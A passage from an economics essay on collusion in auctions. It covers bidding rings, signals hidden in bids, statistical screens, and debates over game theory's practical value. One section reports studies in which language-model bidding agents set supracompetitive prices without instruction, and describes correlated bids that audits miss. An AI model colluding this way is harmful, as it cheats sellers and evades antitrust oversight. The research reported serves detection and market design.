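Asker estimated the dealers' true values by working backwards from their bids, much as Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong did for ordinary auctions. On the lots the ring won, prices averaged 96% of the competitive level. Sellers received less than the competitive price on 27% of those lots, by 17% on average. On up to 19% of them, the ring raised the price. Dealers outside the ring probably lost at least as much as the sellers, because the ring outbid them for lots they would otherwise have won or made them pay more.

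Most of the ring's gain went to its weaker members, about $22 of the $27 it earned on an average lot. The stronger dealers may have put up with this because anyone they threw out could have reported the ring to the authorities, as a dealer outside it eventually did.

Asker found no record of members secretly bidding against the ring, which fits the theory that a cheat gains little in a rising-price auction. But the milk rings lasted for decades under first-price rules, where cheating is in theory more tempting. Agranov and Yariv (2017) found in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* that letting laboratory bidders talk lowered prices only a little, but when bidders could also pay each other, over 70% of items sold for close to the minimum. The effects were similar in first-price and second-price auctions. Each auction was a one-off, so bidders could not punish cheating in later rounds.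 The auction format seems to matter much less once bidders can talk and pay each other.

### Messages in the bids

Bidders who can't meet can sometimes propose a deal through their bids. In 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile spectrum under a rule that each new bid had to beat the last by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Since 18.18 plus 10% is about 20, its rival T-Mobil could read this as an offer to take five blocks each at 20 million. T-Mobil raised the bids on the cheaper five to 20 million, Mannesmann didn't bid on them again, and the auction ended after two rounds.

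In a US spectrum auction of 1996 and 1997, US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been about to win, using the last three digits to refer to the Rochester licence. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and then outbid US West in Iowa again, so the threat cost US West nothing and McLeod paid more for the Iowa licences. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz found that only six of the 153 bidders in this auction signalled regularly. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered, and paid significantly less than the others.

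Both cases depended on many licences being for sale at once, open bids, and bidders who knew one another's identities. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk recreated similar conditions in the laboratory. They found that people in repeated rising-price auctions often kept prices low without communicating directly, by signalling, splitting the items or taking turns.

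Farm markets may have the same weakness. *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (Das, Sarkar and Jadhav, 2026) reports code bidding among traders on e-NAM, India's online agricultural market, where each lot draws one to seven bids and everyone can see how much produce has arrived. This evidence is much weaker than the American evidence because the platform publishes only winning prices, while a code would have to be in the sequence of bids. Few bidders and low prices could also mean that few traders wanted the vegetables.

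### Finding a ring in the numbers

Most of these rings came to light because somebody talked. Economists have tried to detect them from the bids alone, and the most developed tests come from studies of Japanese public works auctions.

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, noticed that Japanese procurement auctions tend to have strangely few losing bids just above the winning bid. Suppose a firm has bid for 100 contracts and won 25 of them with bids of 90, and no rival ever bid between 90 and 92. If it had bid just under 92 each time, it would have won the same 25 contracts and earned almost 2 more on each. A firm trying to make money would notice this and bid higher. A bidding ring has a reason to leave the gap, because designated losers who bid well above the winner can't win by accident.

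A firm can't explain away a failed test by saying that it knew different things before each auction. If every bid was the best one given what the firm knew at the time, then no blanket rule, such as adding 2% to every bid, could have earned more on average. The test therefore requires no assumption about what firms knew, and in an extreme case like this one it doesn't require their costs either. It detects bidding that is not competitive in the economist's sense, which could result from incompetence as well as collusion. Many of the Texas power companies would have failed a test of this kind without colluding with anyone. A single firm that fails might just bid badly, but a ring is the more natural explanation when a whole group of regular rivals fails together.

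In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) studied how firms respond when they learn that someone has noticed their collusion. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation awards about 9,000 contracts a year, worth some $17 billion. It grades the quality of each proposal, divides the grade by the price, and picks the highest score. When two competing firms have nearly equal scores, luck decides which one wins, so over many such near-ties the winners and losers should have asked the same prices on average. In a ring, the designated losers ask more. They still come close to winning sometimes, because the ring can set its members' prices in advance but can't control the ministry's grades exactly, and a designated loser may get a good grade.

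The test flagged 242 construction firms. The researchers sent some of them, chosen at random, a letter explaining the test and its result. Afterwards the test no longer flagged the bids of the firms that got letters, but it still flagged the others.

The firms had apparently kept colluding but stopped leaving evidence. Their prices did not fall significantly. More of their bids were above the ministry's secret reserve price, the most it would pay. When bids were nearly tied, the winners still tended to have less work on hand than the losers, as we would expect if the firms were taking turns.

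An antitrust authority can use such tests to decide which firms to investigate, but it should do so quietly. It can run them on old bids, which firms can no longer change, and then look for emails, payments and cartel members willing to confess. Kawai and Nakabayashi warn regulators against sharing detailed evidence with suspects. Publicity might work better than private letters, since NASDAQ dealers changed their quotes immediately after newspapers reported that they might be colluding. The tests require data on losing bids.

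### What the seller can change

The simplest defence is to limit what bidders can communicate through their bids. After the Rochester episode, the FCC made bidders choose from a list of set amounts, so they could no longer hide a licence number in the last digits of a bid. It later hid bidders' identities during the auction too, so they could not tell whom to punish. In a 2009 study, Patrick Bajari and Jungwon Yeo compared four US spectrum auctions and found fewer signs of retaliation and other suspicious bidding under the newer rules. They acknowledged that the auctions also differed in other ways, which limits what a simple comparison can show.

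Marshall and Marx show that whether a bidding ring works in a rising-price or second-price auction can depend on small details, such as how bidders register and what the auctioneer reveals during the bidding. If the auctioneer announces who holds the high bid, the ring can see immediately whether a member has cheated, unless that member was able to register under another name.

A reserve price limits how much the seller loses to collusion, but it doesn't make collusion less stable. In the rotation example with a reserve of 60, each turn is worth 40 instead of 100, but cheating is also worth 40, so δ still has to be at least about 0.62. The seller gets 60 instead of nothing, and the bidders have less to gain from risking prison.

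In procurement, a minimum bid can lower prices by making collusion harder to sustain. Suppose two firms can each do a job for 50, and the buyer pays at most 100. If they take turns winning at 100, the winner earns 50 each time. A price war would leave them with no profit, but if the buyer rejects bids below 70, each firm still earns an average of 10 per contract in a price war. Because this punishment is milder, turn-taking lasts only if firms value profit from the next contract at about 0.72 or more of the same profit today, up from 0.62 without the minimum. The minimum also keeps prices up when firms compete, so it helps only where collusion is likely.

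Holding fewer, larger auctions deters collusion less than one might expect. If firms discount profits by 5% a year, the discount factor δ between five-year contracts is still 0.77. At that rate, two firms could still collude by taking turns to win unless contracts ran for more than nine years. Attracting a new bidder is usually better, because an outsider need not be part of the agreement.

Ending an auction with sealed bids gives a bidder who breaks a collusive agreement a chance to win before the others can respond, which is one argument for the "Anglo-Dutch" design. The low-revenue 3G sales and Denmark's successful sealed-bid sale support this argument, although differences in entry explain much of the contrast between them. Laboratory evidence suggests the format alone won't achieve much against a ring whose members can meet and pay one another.

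Publishing the bids helped the milk dairies police each other, but outsiders need published bids to look for suspicious gaps.

### Algorithms that settle on low bids

Software now places many of the bids in repeated auctions, and it could collude without anybody intending it. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of how much each possible bid earns, usually places the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. The programs they tested had no memory of who had bid what, so they couldn't punish a rival for an earlier bid.

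Two such programs bid against each other in a million auctions for an item worth 1 to both, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95. The researchers repeated this a thousand times. Under second-price rules the seller ended up with 0.95 per auction, the competitive result. Under first-price rules it got an average of 0.24.

The low prices come from a cycle. Suppose both programs bid 0.30 and earn 0.35 each on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time, earns 0.65 and keeps that bid. The other now earns nothing and experiments until it also reaches 0.35. Both then earn 0.325, which is less than their recorded earnings from bidding 0.30, so both drift back down. Under second-price rules, bids do not fall back this way, because a winner pays the rival's bid and has no reason to lower its own.

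Giving the programs the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auction competitive again. A program can then calculate what every bid would have earned. Because 0.30 would now lose to 0.35, the program doesn't return to 0.30, and bids climb to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when its display exchange switched to first-price auctions.

These results are the opposite of those for human rings, which collude more easily in second-price auctions and when the auctioneer publishes bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that publishing bids might also help programs collude if they remember past bids, because they could use the information to take turns winning.

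The results also depend on the set-up. With a third bidder, low first-price bids were harder to sustain unless the programs gave more weight to future profits. A reserve price of 0.2 mostly removed only the lowest outcomes. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) examines programs of this kind in a broader class of games, and its subtitle, "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", suggests that their collusion eventually breaks down but may last a long time. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* links the low revenue to specific versions of Q-learning in which both bidders use the same program. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the big advertising platforms mostly use budget-pacing algorithms, which solve a different problem. This seems to me the most serious objection to applying the result to advertising today.

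Language models differ from earlier bidding programs because they are trained on text about price wars and can reason about them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model agents quickly set prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions changed prices substantially. They found similar behaviour in first-price auctions with two bidders, even though each bidder learned the lowest bid that would have won, which had been enough feedback to make the Q-learning programs compete.

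Later experiments disagree about what stops such agents:

- **Talking.** In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where both buyers and sellers make offers, sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. They also colluded sooner when they were under pressure to earn more.
- **Mixing models.** *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience weaken collusion on prices, but differences in model size can strengthen it, because the smaller model follows the larger one's lead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also finds that mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion.
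- **Instructions.** In the *Fragility* experiments, simply telling the agents not to collude reduced it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites another study in which a ban in the instructions did not work but an enforcement mechanism did.

Changing one sentence in the prompt can change the outcome, so these experiments can't show how common collusion will be among real bidding agents. But they do make it hard to argue that collusion needs a human plan.

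*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a problem that can arise without learning or threats. Two firms use bidding agents built on the same model, so their bids tend to move together. Suppose each agent bids 4 half the time and 6 half the time. If they choose independently, the higher bid is 6 in three auctions out of four, and the seller gets 5.5 on average. If they always make the same choice, the seller gets 5 on average. Each firm still bids 4 and 6 equally often, so an audit that checks whether each firm's own prices are competitive will find nothing wrong. An auditor has to check whether the firms' bids move together more than public information would explain. The Japanese rings, by contrast, were detected because their bids were too far apart.

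Field evidence so far comes mostly from posted prices. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite research that found higher margins at German petrol stations after they adopted automated pricing, and other work that found online retailers' software moved prices in cycles that weakened competition. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports that bids in one existing auction market are linked strongly enough for the mechanism it describes to matter. In ordinary advertising auctions, a researcher would have to separate collusion from bid shading, budgets and poor bidding, which can also lower the seller's revenue.

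## Why these predictions hold and others fail

In theory, collusion unravels when bidders know which auction will be the last. Experimenters have tested this kind of argument on games much simpler than an auction, and people rarely behave as it predicts. These failures help explain why the theory predicts more accurately for reserve prices and sealed bids.

### Games where the prediction fails

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. You work out the last move, assume everybody foresees it, work out the move before it, and so on back to the start.

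In a 1992 defence of game theory, Myerson imagined police who keep arresting the same two suspects. If neither confesses, each spends one day in jail, and if both confess, each spends five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets six days. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by a day whatever the other does, so if they are arrested only once, both confess, although both would be better off keeping quiet. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the suspects know that there will be exactly ten arrests, backward induction predicts that they will confess every time and each spend 50 days in jail instead of 10.

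In a 1986 experiment, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 series of ten such rounds. Most pairs learned to cooperate until near the end of a series and then defect. With practice, they defected earlier. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel found the same pattern in a 2018 study that combined earlier experiments with a new one. Experience moves people in the direction the theory predicts, but slowly.

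The centipede game shows a larger failure. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. These are the payoffs in dollars that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used:

| Move | Player | Gets by stopping | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Black | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | White | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Black | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | White | 64 | 16 |
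| 6 | Black | 128 | 32 |

If nobody stops, White gets $256 and Black gets $64. At the last move, Black stops to get $128 instead of $64. White foresees this and stops at move 5 to get $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so White should stop at the first move and take $4.

Few players stop at once in the centipede game. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, tested versions with four and six moves. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player stopped at once in 7% of four-move games (15% when the stakes were higher) and 1% of six-move games. Caltech's magazine reported that only one of 138 subjects stopped at every opportunity.

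Chess players are used to reasoning backwards, so they should be the most likely to stop at once in the centipede game, as theory predicts. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of them did, including every Grandmaster. Levitt and colleagues recruited 206 players at two American tournaments and found that only 3.9% stopped at once. None of the 16 Grandmasters did. The same players also played a race to 100, where two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Nearly 60% of the players solved this game perfectly, and none of those stopped at once in the centipede game. So it's unlikely that people pass because they can't reason backwards. They may pass because they expect the other player to pass too.

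Selten invented the chain-store game in 1978. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each nothing. In the last town the chain has no reason to fight, so it shares. By backward induction it shares in all 20 towns and earns 40. Common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals, because the chain would earn 85 if three price wars scared off the other 17. Selten accepted the logic but doubted that anyone, including himself, would follow it. In a 1994 experiment by Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin, players in the chain's role regularly fought early rivals.

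In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim an amount, and both receive the lower of the two claims. The person who claimed more then pays a fixed sum R to the person who claimed less. If your rival claims 300 cents, you do best by claiming 299. Your rival, expecting this, should claim 298, and so on down to the lowest amount allowed. Theory therefore predicts the lowest claim for any R above one cent.

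In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), subjects could claim from 180 to 300 cents. With R at 180, about 80% made the predicted claim of 180. With R at 5, about 80% claimed the maximum of 300. These subjects played only once, but the prediction still fails after practice when R is small. Monica Capra and colleagues (1999) had people play ten rounds with claims from 80 to 200. Towards the end, the average claim was about 81 with R at 80, but about 195 with R at 5, because subjects had learned that high claims earned more when R was small.

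### Small changes that matter too much

For each game in which people behaved as predicted, Goeree and Holt changed the payoffs to make a version in which they didn't. In one game, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row gets 80 cents for top-left or bottom-right and 40 cents otherwise, and Column gets 40 cents when Row gets 80 and 80 when Row gets 40. Row should pick each option half the time, and 48% of the subjects in Row's place picked top. When Goeree and Holt raised Row's prize for top-left from 80 cents to $3.20, 96% picked top. In equilibrium Row should still pick top half the time, because Row's mix has to make left and right equally good for Column, and Column's payoffs have not changed.

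Conversely, a tiny change can transform the prediction but hardly affect what people do. In the traveler's dilemma, claiming 300 is a dominant strategy if R is zero, but the only equilibrium is 180 if R is two cents. Two cents would probably make little difference to real claims, since most were still at 300 when R was five cents.

Beliefs can have the same effect. In the centipede game, passing halves a player's money if the other player stops next and quadruples it if the other player passes too, so passing raises a player's expected earnings whenever the other player passes with a probability above 1/7. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that people suspect their opponent might be an altruist. Suppose 3% of people always pass and everybody knows it. Then even selfish players are predicted to pass on the first three moves, because each benefits from being mistaken for an altruist, whereas without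 the altruists the first player is predicted to stop at once.

(Altruism can't be the whole explanation. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, the total payoff stayed the same throughout, so passing brought no joint gain, and subjects still frequently departed from the prediction.)

The chain-store prediction is even more delicate. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that a slight doubt about the chain's preferences can overturn it. Suppose each rival thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain would then fight any early rival that entered, to maintain that suspicion, so in equilibrium the first 11 rivals stay out.

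The same disturbance has little effect in the first-price example, where a bidder with a value of 80 does best by bidding 40. If the rivals lose interest and bid nothing in 3% of auctions, the best bid drops to about 38.5. If instead a rival bids an absurdly high amount in 3% of auctions, the best bid stays at exactly 40, because the bidder can't win those auctions anyway. A few odd rivals change the best bid about as much as they change the record of past bids.

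In common-value auctions, by contrast, small differences between bidders can matter a great deal, as Klemperer points out. Suppose two companies bid for the same asset in a rising auction and one of them gains slightly more from owning it. The other can expect to win mainly when its rival has bad news about the asset, so it bids cautiously. The favoured company then runs less risk of overpaying if it wins, so it bids more boldly, which makes the other more cautious still. In the extreme case, the weaker company hardly ever wins, although it values the asset almost as much.

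### Which conditions matter

Game theory may work better in auctions because the rules are written down, payoffs are in money, bidders get frequent feedback and data on their rivals, small errors lead to only small losses, and sellers can experiment. We can check each of these possible explanations against the cases.

Written rules and money can't be enough to make the predictions hold, because the laboratory games have both, more completely than any real auction, and the predictions still fail. They do help a theorist write down the right game, as long as the rules cover everything important. In the European 3G sales, the rules didn't cover the mergers that reduced the number of bidders, or the order in which countries held their sales. Klemperer lists the number of bidders in the nine western European sales in sequence: 13, 6, 7, 6, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 5. Weak companies entered the early sales,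 before they had worked out that they were weak. Some designers seemed unaware that their own auction was one in a series.

The assumption that bidders care only about money is also an approximation. Hong Kong's advisers wanted all winners to pay the same price partly because managers hate to be seen paying more than a rival. The oil company geologists who raised their estimates did so to keep drilling, not to maximize the company's profit.

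**Frequent feedback.** Faster feedback doesn't line up with better bidding:

| Market | Wait before a bidder can judge its bid | What it learns about rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | 5 to 10 years | every bid | most large companies made money |
| British frequency response | about a month | every bid | near equilibrium after about four years |
| Texas electricity | 2 days | total of all offers | all but one company earned less than half of the attainable profit |
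| Display ads after the rule change | hours | mainly its own wins and losses | many bids still too high after three months |

Fast feedback isn't enough by itself. The oil companies waited longest for results but did well, probably because they had enough at stake to hire statisticians, while the smaller Texas companies had nobody whose job was to look at the results. One-off sales give bidders no chance to recover from a mistake. In a 1998 Dutch spectrum sale that raised over 800 million euros, one bidder apparently lost its right to bid on further licences by accident.

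**Data on rivals.** This condition matters most. A Texas company could have earned almost all of its attainable profit by responding to its rivals' offers from three days before, without any theory of how those rivals think. The same approach works even in the centipede game, where a player who knows that most people pass on their first move can apply the 1/7 rule, pass, and earn more than a player who follows the equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma with R at 5, a claim of 299 against a rival who claims 300 earns 304 cents, while the equilibrium claim earns 185.

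In the contrast games, equilibrium fails as a forecast, and as advice to anyone who takes the forecast literally, but this doesn't count against the idea of a best response. The theory helps a bidder much less in a spectrum auction, because the bidder has no record of a thousand similar sales and has to guess what its rivals are thinking.

When a bidder's profit changes little near the best bid, advice is safer because a rough estimate of rivals' bids still gives a good bid. But forecasts are worse, because people who lose little by deviating have little reason to stop. In the traveler's dilemma, a person who claims 300 against a rival who claims 180 still receives 175 if the penalty for the higher claim (R) is 5, but receives nothing if R is 180. Subjects behaved as predicted only when mistakes lost them a lot of money. In first-price auctions, the bidders' small losses can add up to a noticeable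 gain for the seller, so a revenue forecast can be wrong even when every bidder is doing nearly as well as possible.

**A seller who can experiment.** Yahoo could try new reserve prices on most of its keywords and compare them with the rest, but a government that sells a band of spectrum once can't experiment this way. It can run a laboratory test first, though the subjects may lack the real bidders' experience. Klemperer describes an experiment that copied the rules of Germany's 1999 spectrum auction to advise one of the bidders. The subjects competed hard for all ten blocks in every session, while the real bidders quickly shared them. In that case, elementary theory about collusion was a better guide than the experiment.

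Sellers also need theory to decide what to test. Yahoo calculated its reserve prices from a formula in auction theory, and finding good ones by trial and error would have taken far longer.

### The case against game theory

Rubinstein's view is much harsher than the mixed record above. In Roell's interview, he says he "categorically cannot see any case where game theory could be helpful". He has made major contributions to the theory and doesn't dislike it. In *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists* (2017), he compares a model to a Chekhov story, which can clarify how we think about a situation without giving anybody instructions for tomorrow. He writes that in forty years no model has persuaded him that economic theory might have direct practical use.

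Rubinstein also thinks the public confuses theorists with their theory. Some theorists are clever, have good judgement and may give excellent advice, but a clever person who knew the industry and no game theory would do as well. A person who knows only the theory may do worse. Rubinstein once asked a class to guess two thirds of the average guess, with 1 as the lowest number allowed. The equilibrium is for everybody to choose 1, and about a fifth of the students did, but the winning number was 18.

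The history of auctions supports Rubinstein more than admirers of auction theory usually admit. Atlantic's researchers dealt with the winner's curse without an equilibrium model, and Google's engineers designed GSP without help from auction theorists. Bid-shading software estimates the odds of winning from past data, and would work just as well if the rival bids were not strategic. In New Zealand, the government followed consultants' advice to use second-price auctions and sold a licence for NZ$6. One could fairly conclude that auction theory is useful when it treats rivals as a probability distribution, and that expert advice has gone most wrong on the strategic part.

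The German 3G sale is an example of that second part. Mannesmann's advisers apparently expected T-Mobil to accept a signal to cut back its demand, as it had in 1999. According to Klemperer, T-Mobil's main advisers had not worked on the earlier auction and didn't trust Mannesmann. T-Mobil ignored the signal and drove up the total price by 15 billion euros before both companies settled for the two blocks each that Mannesmann had proposed. Equilibrium theory allowed either outcome, so the two sides could not use it to predict which would happen.

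Michael Rothkopf, an operations researcher, argued for decades that auction models rest on assumptions that real sales violate. *Relevance to Practice and Auction Theory*, a memorial essay for him, describes most auction models as more abstract than necessary but notes some steps towards practical advice. In a 1990 article with Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn, Rothkopf asked why sealed-bid second-price auctions were so rare if they were so good. One of their answers was that a truthful bid reveals a bidder's value to people who can use it later.

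Suppose an item is worth 10 to a company, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the company's suppliers and unions see its bid afterwards. If it bids 10 and pays 6, they know it has gained 4 and will ask for a share. If they always get half of the gap between the bid and the price, the company's best bid falls from 10 to about 6.7. The auction still follows Vickrey's rules, but truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy, because a higher bid increases what the company must later give its suppliers and unions.

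### What the defenders answer

Myerson concedes much of this. He names three limits of game theory: people aren't always rational, the players may not share the theorist's picture of the game, and many games have several equilibria. When there are several, he thinks culture and psychology decide which one people expect. The two suspects in his example could settle on an equilibrium where they keep quiet when innocent and confess when guilty, and an outsider couldn't predict this from the payoffs. This also describes the German sale fairly well.

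But he asks what critics would use instead. Suppose a seller switches from first-price to second-price rules. A psychologist who predicts behaviour from people's perceptions and past behaviour would expect no change, because the bidder still fills in the same sheet of paper at the same typewriter. Only a theory in which people care about consequences predicts that the bids will change.

A later change in the display advertising market tested this in the opposite direction, with mixed results. Revenue returned towards its old level within weeks, as expected from Myerson's argument. But the large advertisers that Alcobendas and Zeithammer followed barely lowered their bids, which is close to what the psychologist would have predicted.

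The reserve price formula seems to be the best counterexample to Rubinstein's categorical claim. It comes straight from a theorem, it contradicts the natural guess that a seller with more bidders should set a higher reserve, and Yahoo earned more by using it. As Rubinstein could point out, the formula just gives the price a monopolist would charge a single customer, which economists knew long before game theory. But the proof that this price is still best when bidders compete is a result in game theory.

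Klemperer defends game theory for its help with smaller distinctions. Hong Kong's officials, for example, accepted a rule change that looked small but left newcomers little hope of winning. The incumbents who lobbied for it evidently understood its effect, which anyone can see by thinking through the bidders' incentives. Klemperer argues that undergraduate economics of this kind prevents more disasters than advanced theorems do, and that a focus on advanced theorems contributed to several. Like Rubinstein, he wants advisers who know the situation, but he thinks they learn what to look for from the theory.

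### Who deserves credit for the 1994 auction

Admirers of game theory cite the US spectrum auctions more often than any other case. Rubinstein told Roell that the press and some theorists were wrong to call the auctions a triumph of the field, and several historians and philosophers have examined the claim in detail.

Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, stresses that phone companies hired many of the game theorists who submitted proposals to the FCC. Milgrom and Wilson worked for Pacific Bell, and Barry Nalebuff worked for Bell Atlantic. Nik-Khah argues that the proposals followed the clients' interests and that public goals, such as spreading licences among small and minority-owned firms, suffered. Economists do work for both governments and companies. Klemperer repeats a rumour that one company spent more on economists to lobby against the British 3G design than the government spent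 on economic advice during the three-year design process, and that two of the company's economists were Nobel prize winners.

The philosopher Francesco Guala emphasizes laboratory experiments. Nobody could calculate how the activity rule, the bid increments and the closing rule would work together, so Charles Plott's group at Caltech ran test auctions with the proposed rules and checked the software. Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott argued in 2009 that the models served mainly as a source of ideas. In their view, testing the whole package made the design reliable, so its success does little to confirm the models.

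In 2000, six years after the FCC's first simultaneous auction, Milgrom published a proof that this kind of auction ends close to market-clearing prices if the licences are substitutes and bidders always bid for what they want at current prices. But many of the FCC's licences were complements, worth more together than apart, and market-clearing prices may not exist for complements. Suppose a national company values licences A and B at 20 together and nothing apart, while a local firm wants only one and would pay 12 for either. The national company should get both, because it values the pair at more than 12. But each licence has to cost at least 12 to keep the local firm from wanting it, and the national company won't pay 24 for the pair. So no theorem could have guaranteed a good result for the licences the FCC was selling.

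Market designers mostly accept these facts and draw a different conclusion. In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics, compared market design to building bridges. Simple physics explains why a suspension bridge stands up, but the builder also needs to know about metal, soil and wind, and has to test models of the parts that no formula covers. Roth thinks a market designer likewise needs theory, experiments and computation, so he doesn't treat them as rivals.

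Roth's main example is the market that assigns new doctors to hospitals. Theory recommends a stable match, one in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Roth compared eight schemes that British regions and hospitals had used since the 1960s. Both stable schemes survived, and four of the six unstable ones collapsed. The two unstable survivors, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, served very small markets where people may have felt obliged to behave well. Roth and John Kagel then recreated the two kinds of scheme in a laboratory, and the unstable one failed again. When Roth helped to redesign the American scheme in the 1990s, couples who wanted jobs near each other did not fit the theory's assumptions, so he and Elliott Peranson relied on computer tests using the preference lists that doctors and hospitals had submitted in earlier years.

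Part of this quarrel is about facts. Nik-Khah and the designers disagree about whether the companies' money made the American rules worse for the public, and one could look for evidence in who won the licences and what they did with them. Rubinstein's claim that a clever outsider would advise as well as a theorist is also testable. A researcher could randomly assign bidders to receive advice based on theory or advice from experienced traders, then compare their profits. Studies like the one in Texas calculate what bidders would have earned from a best response, but they don't test how well a clever outsider would have advised them.

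The remaining disagreement is about what counts as applying a theory. If the rules have to be deduced from a theorem, the 1994 auction doesn't qualify, but neither does much else in economics or engineering. The auction easily qualifies if applying a theory means using models to find out which rules lead bidders to wait, signal or default, and then testing the fixes. Alexandrova and Northcott would accept that theorists contributed in this way but deny that this confirmed the models. Milgrom and Roth can agree that it didn't and still call the result applied game theory.
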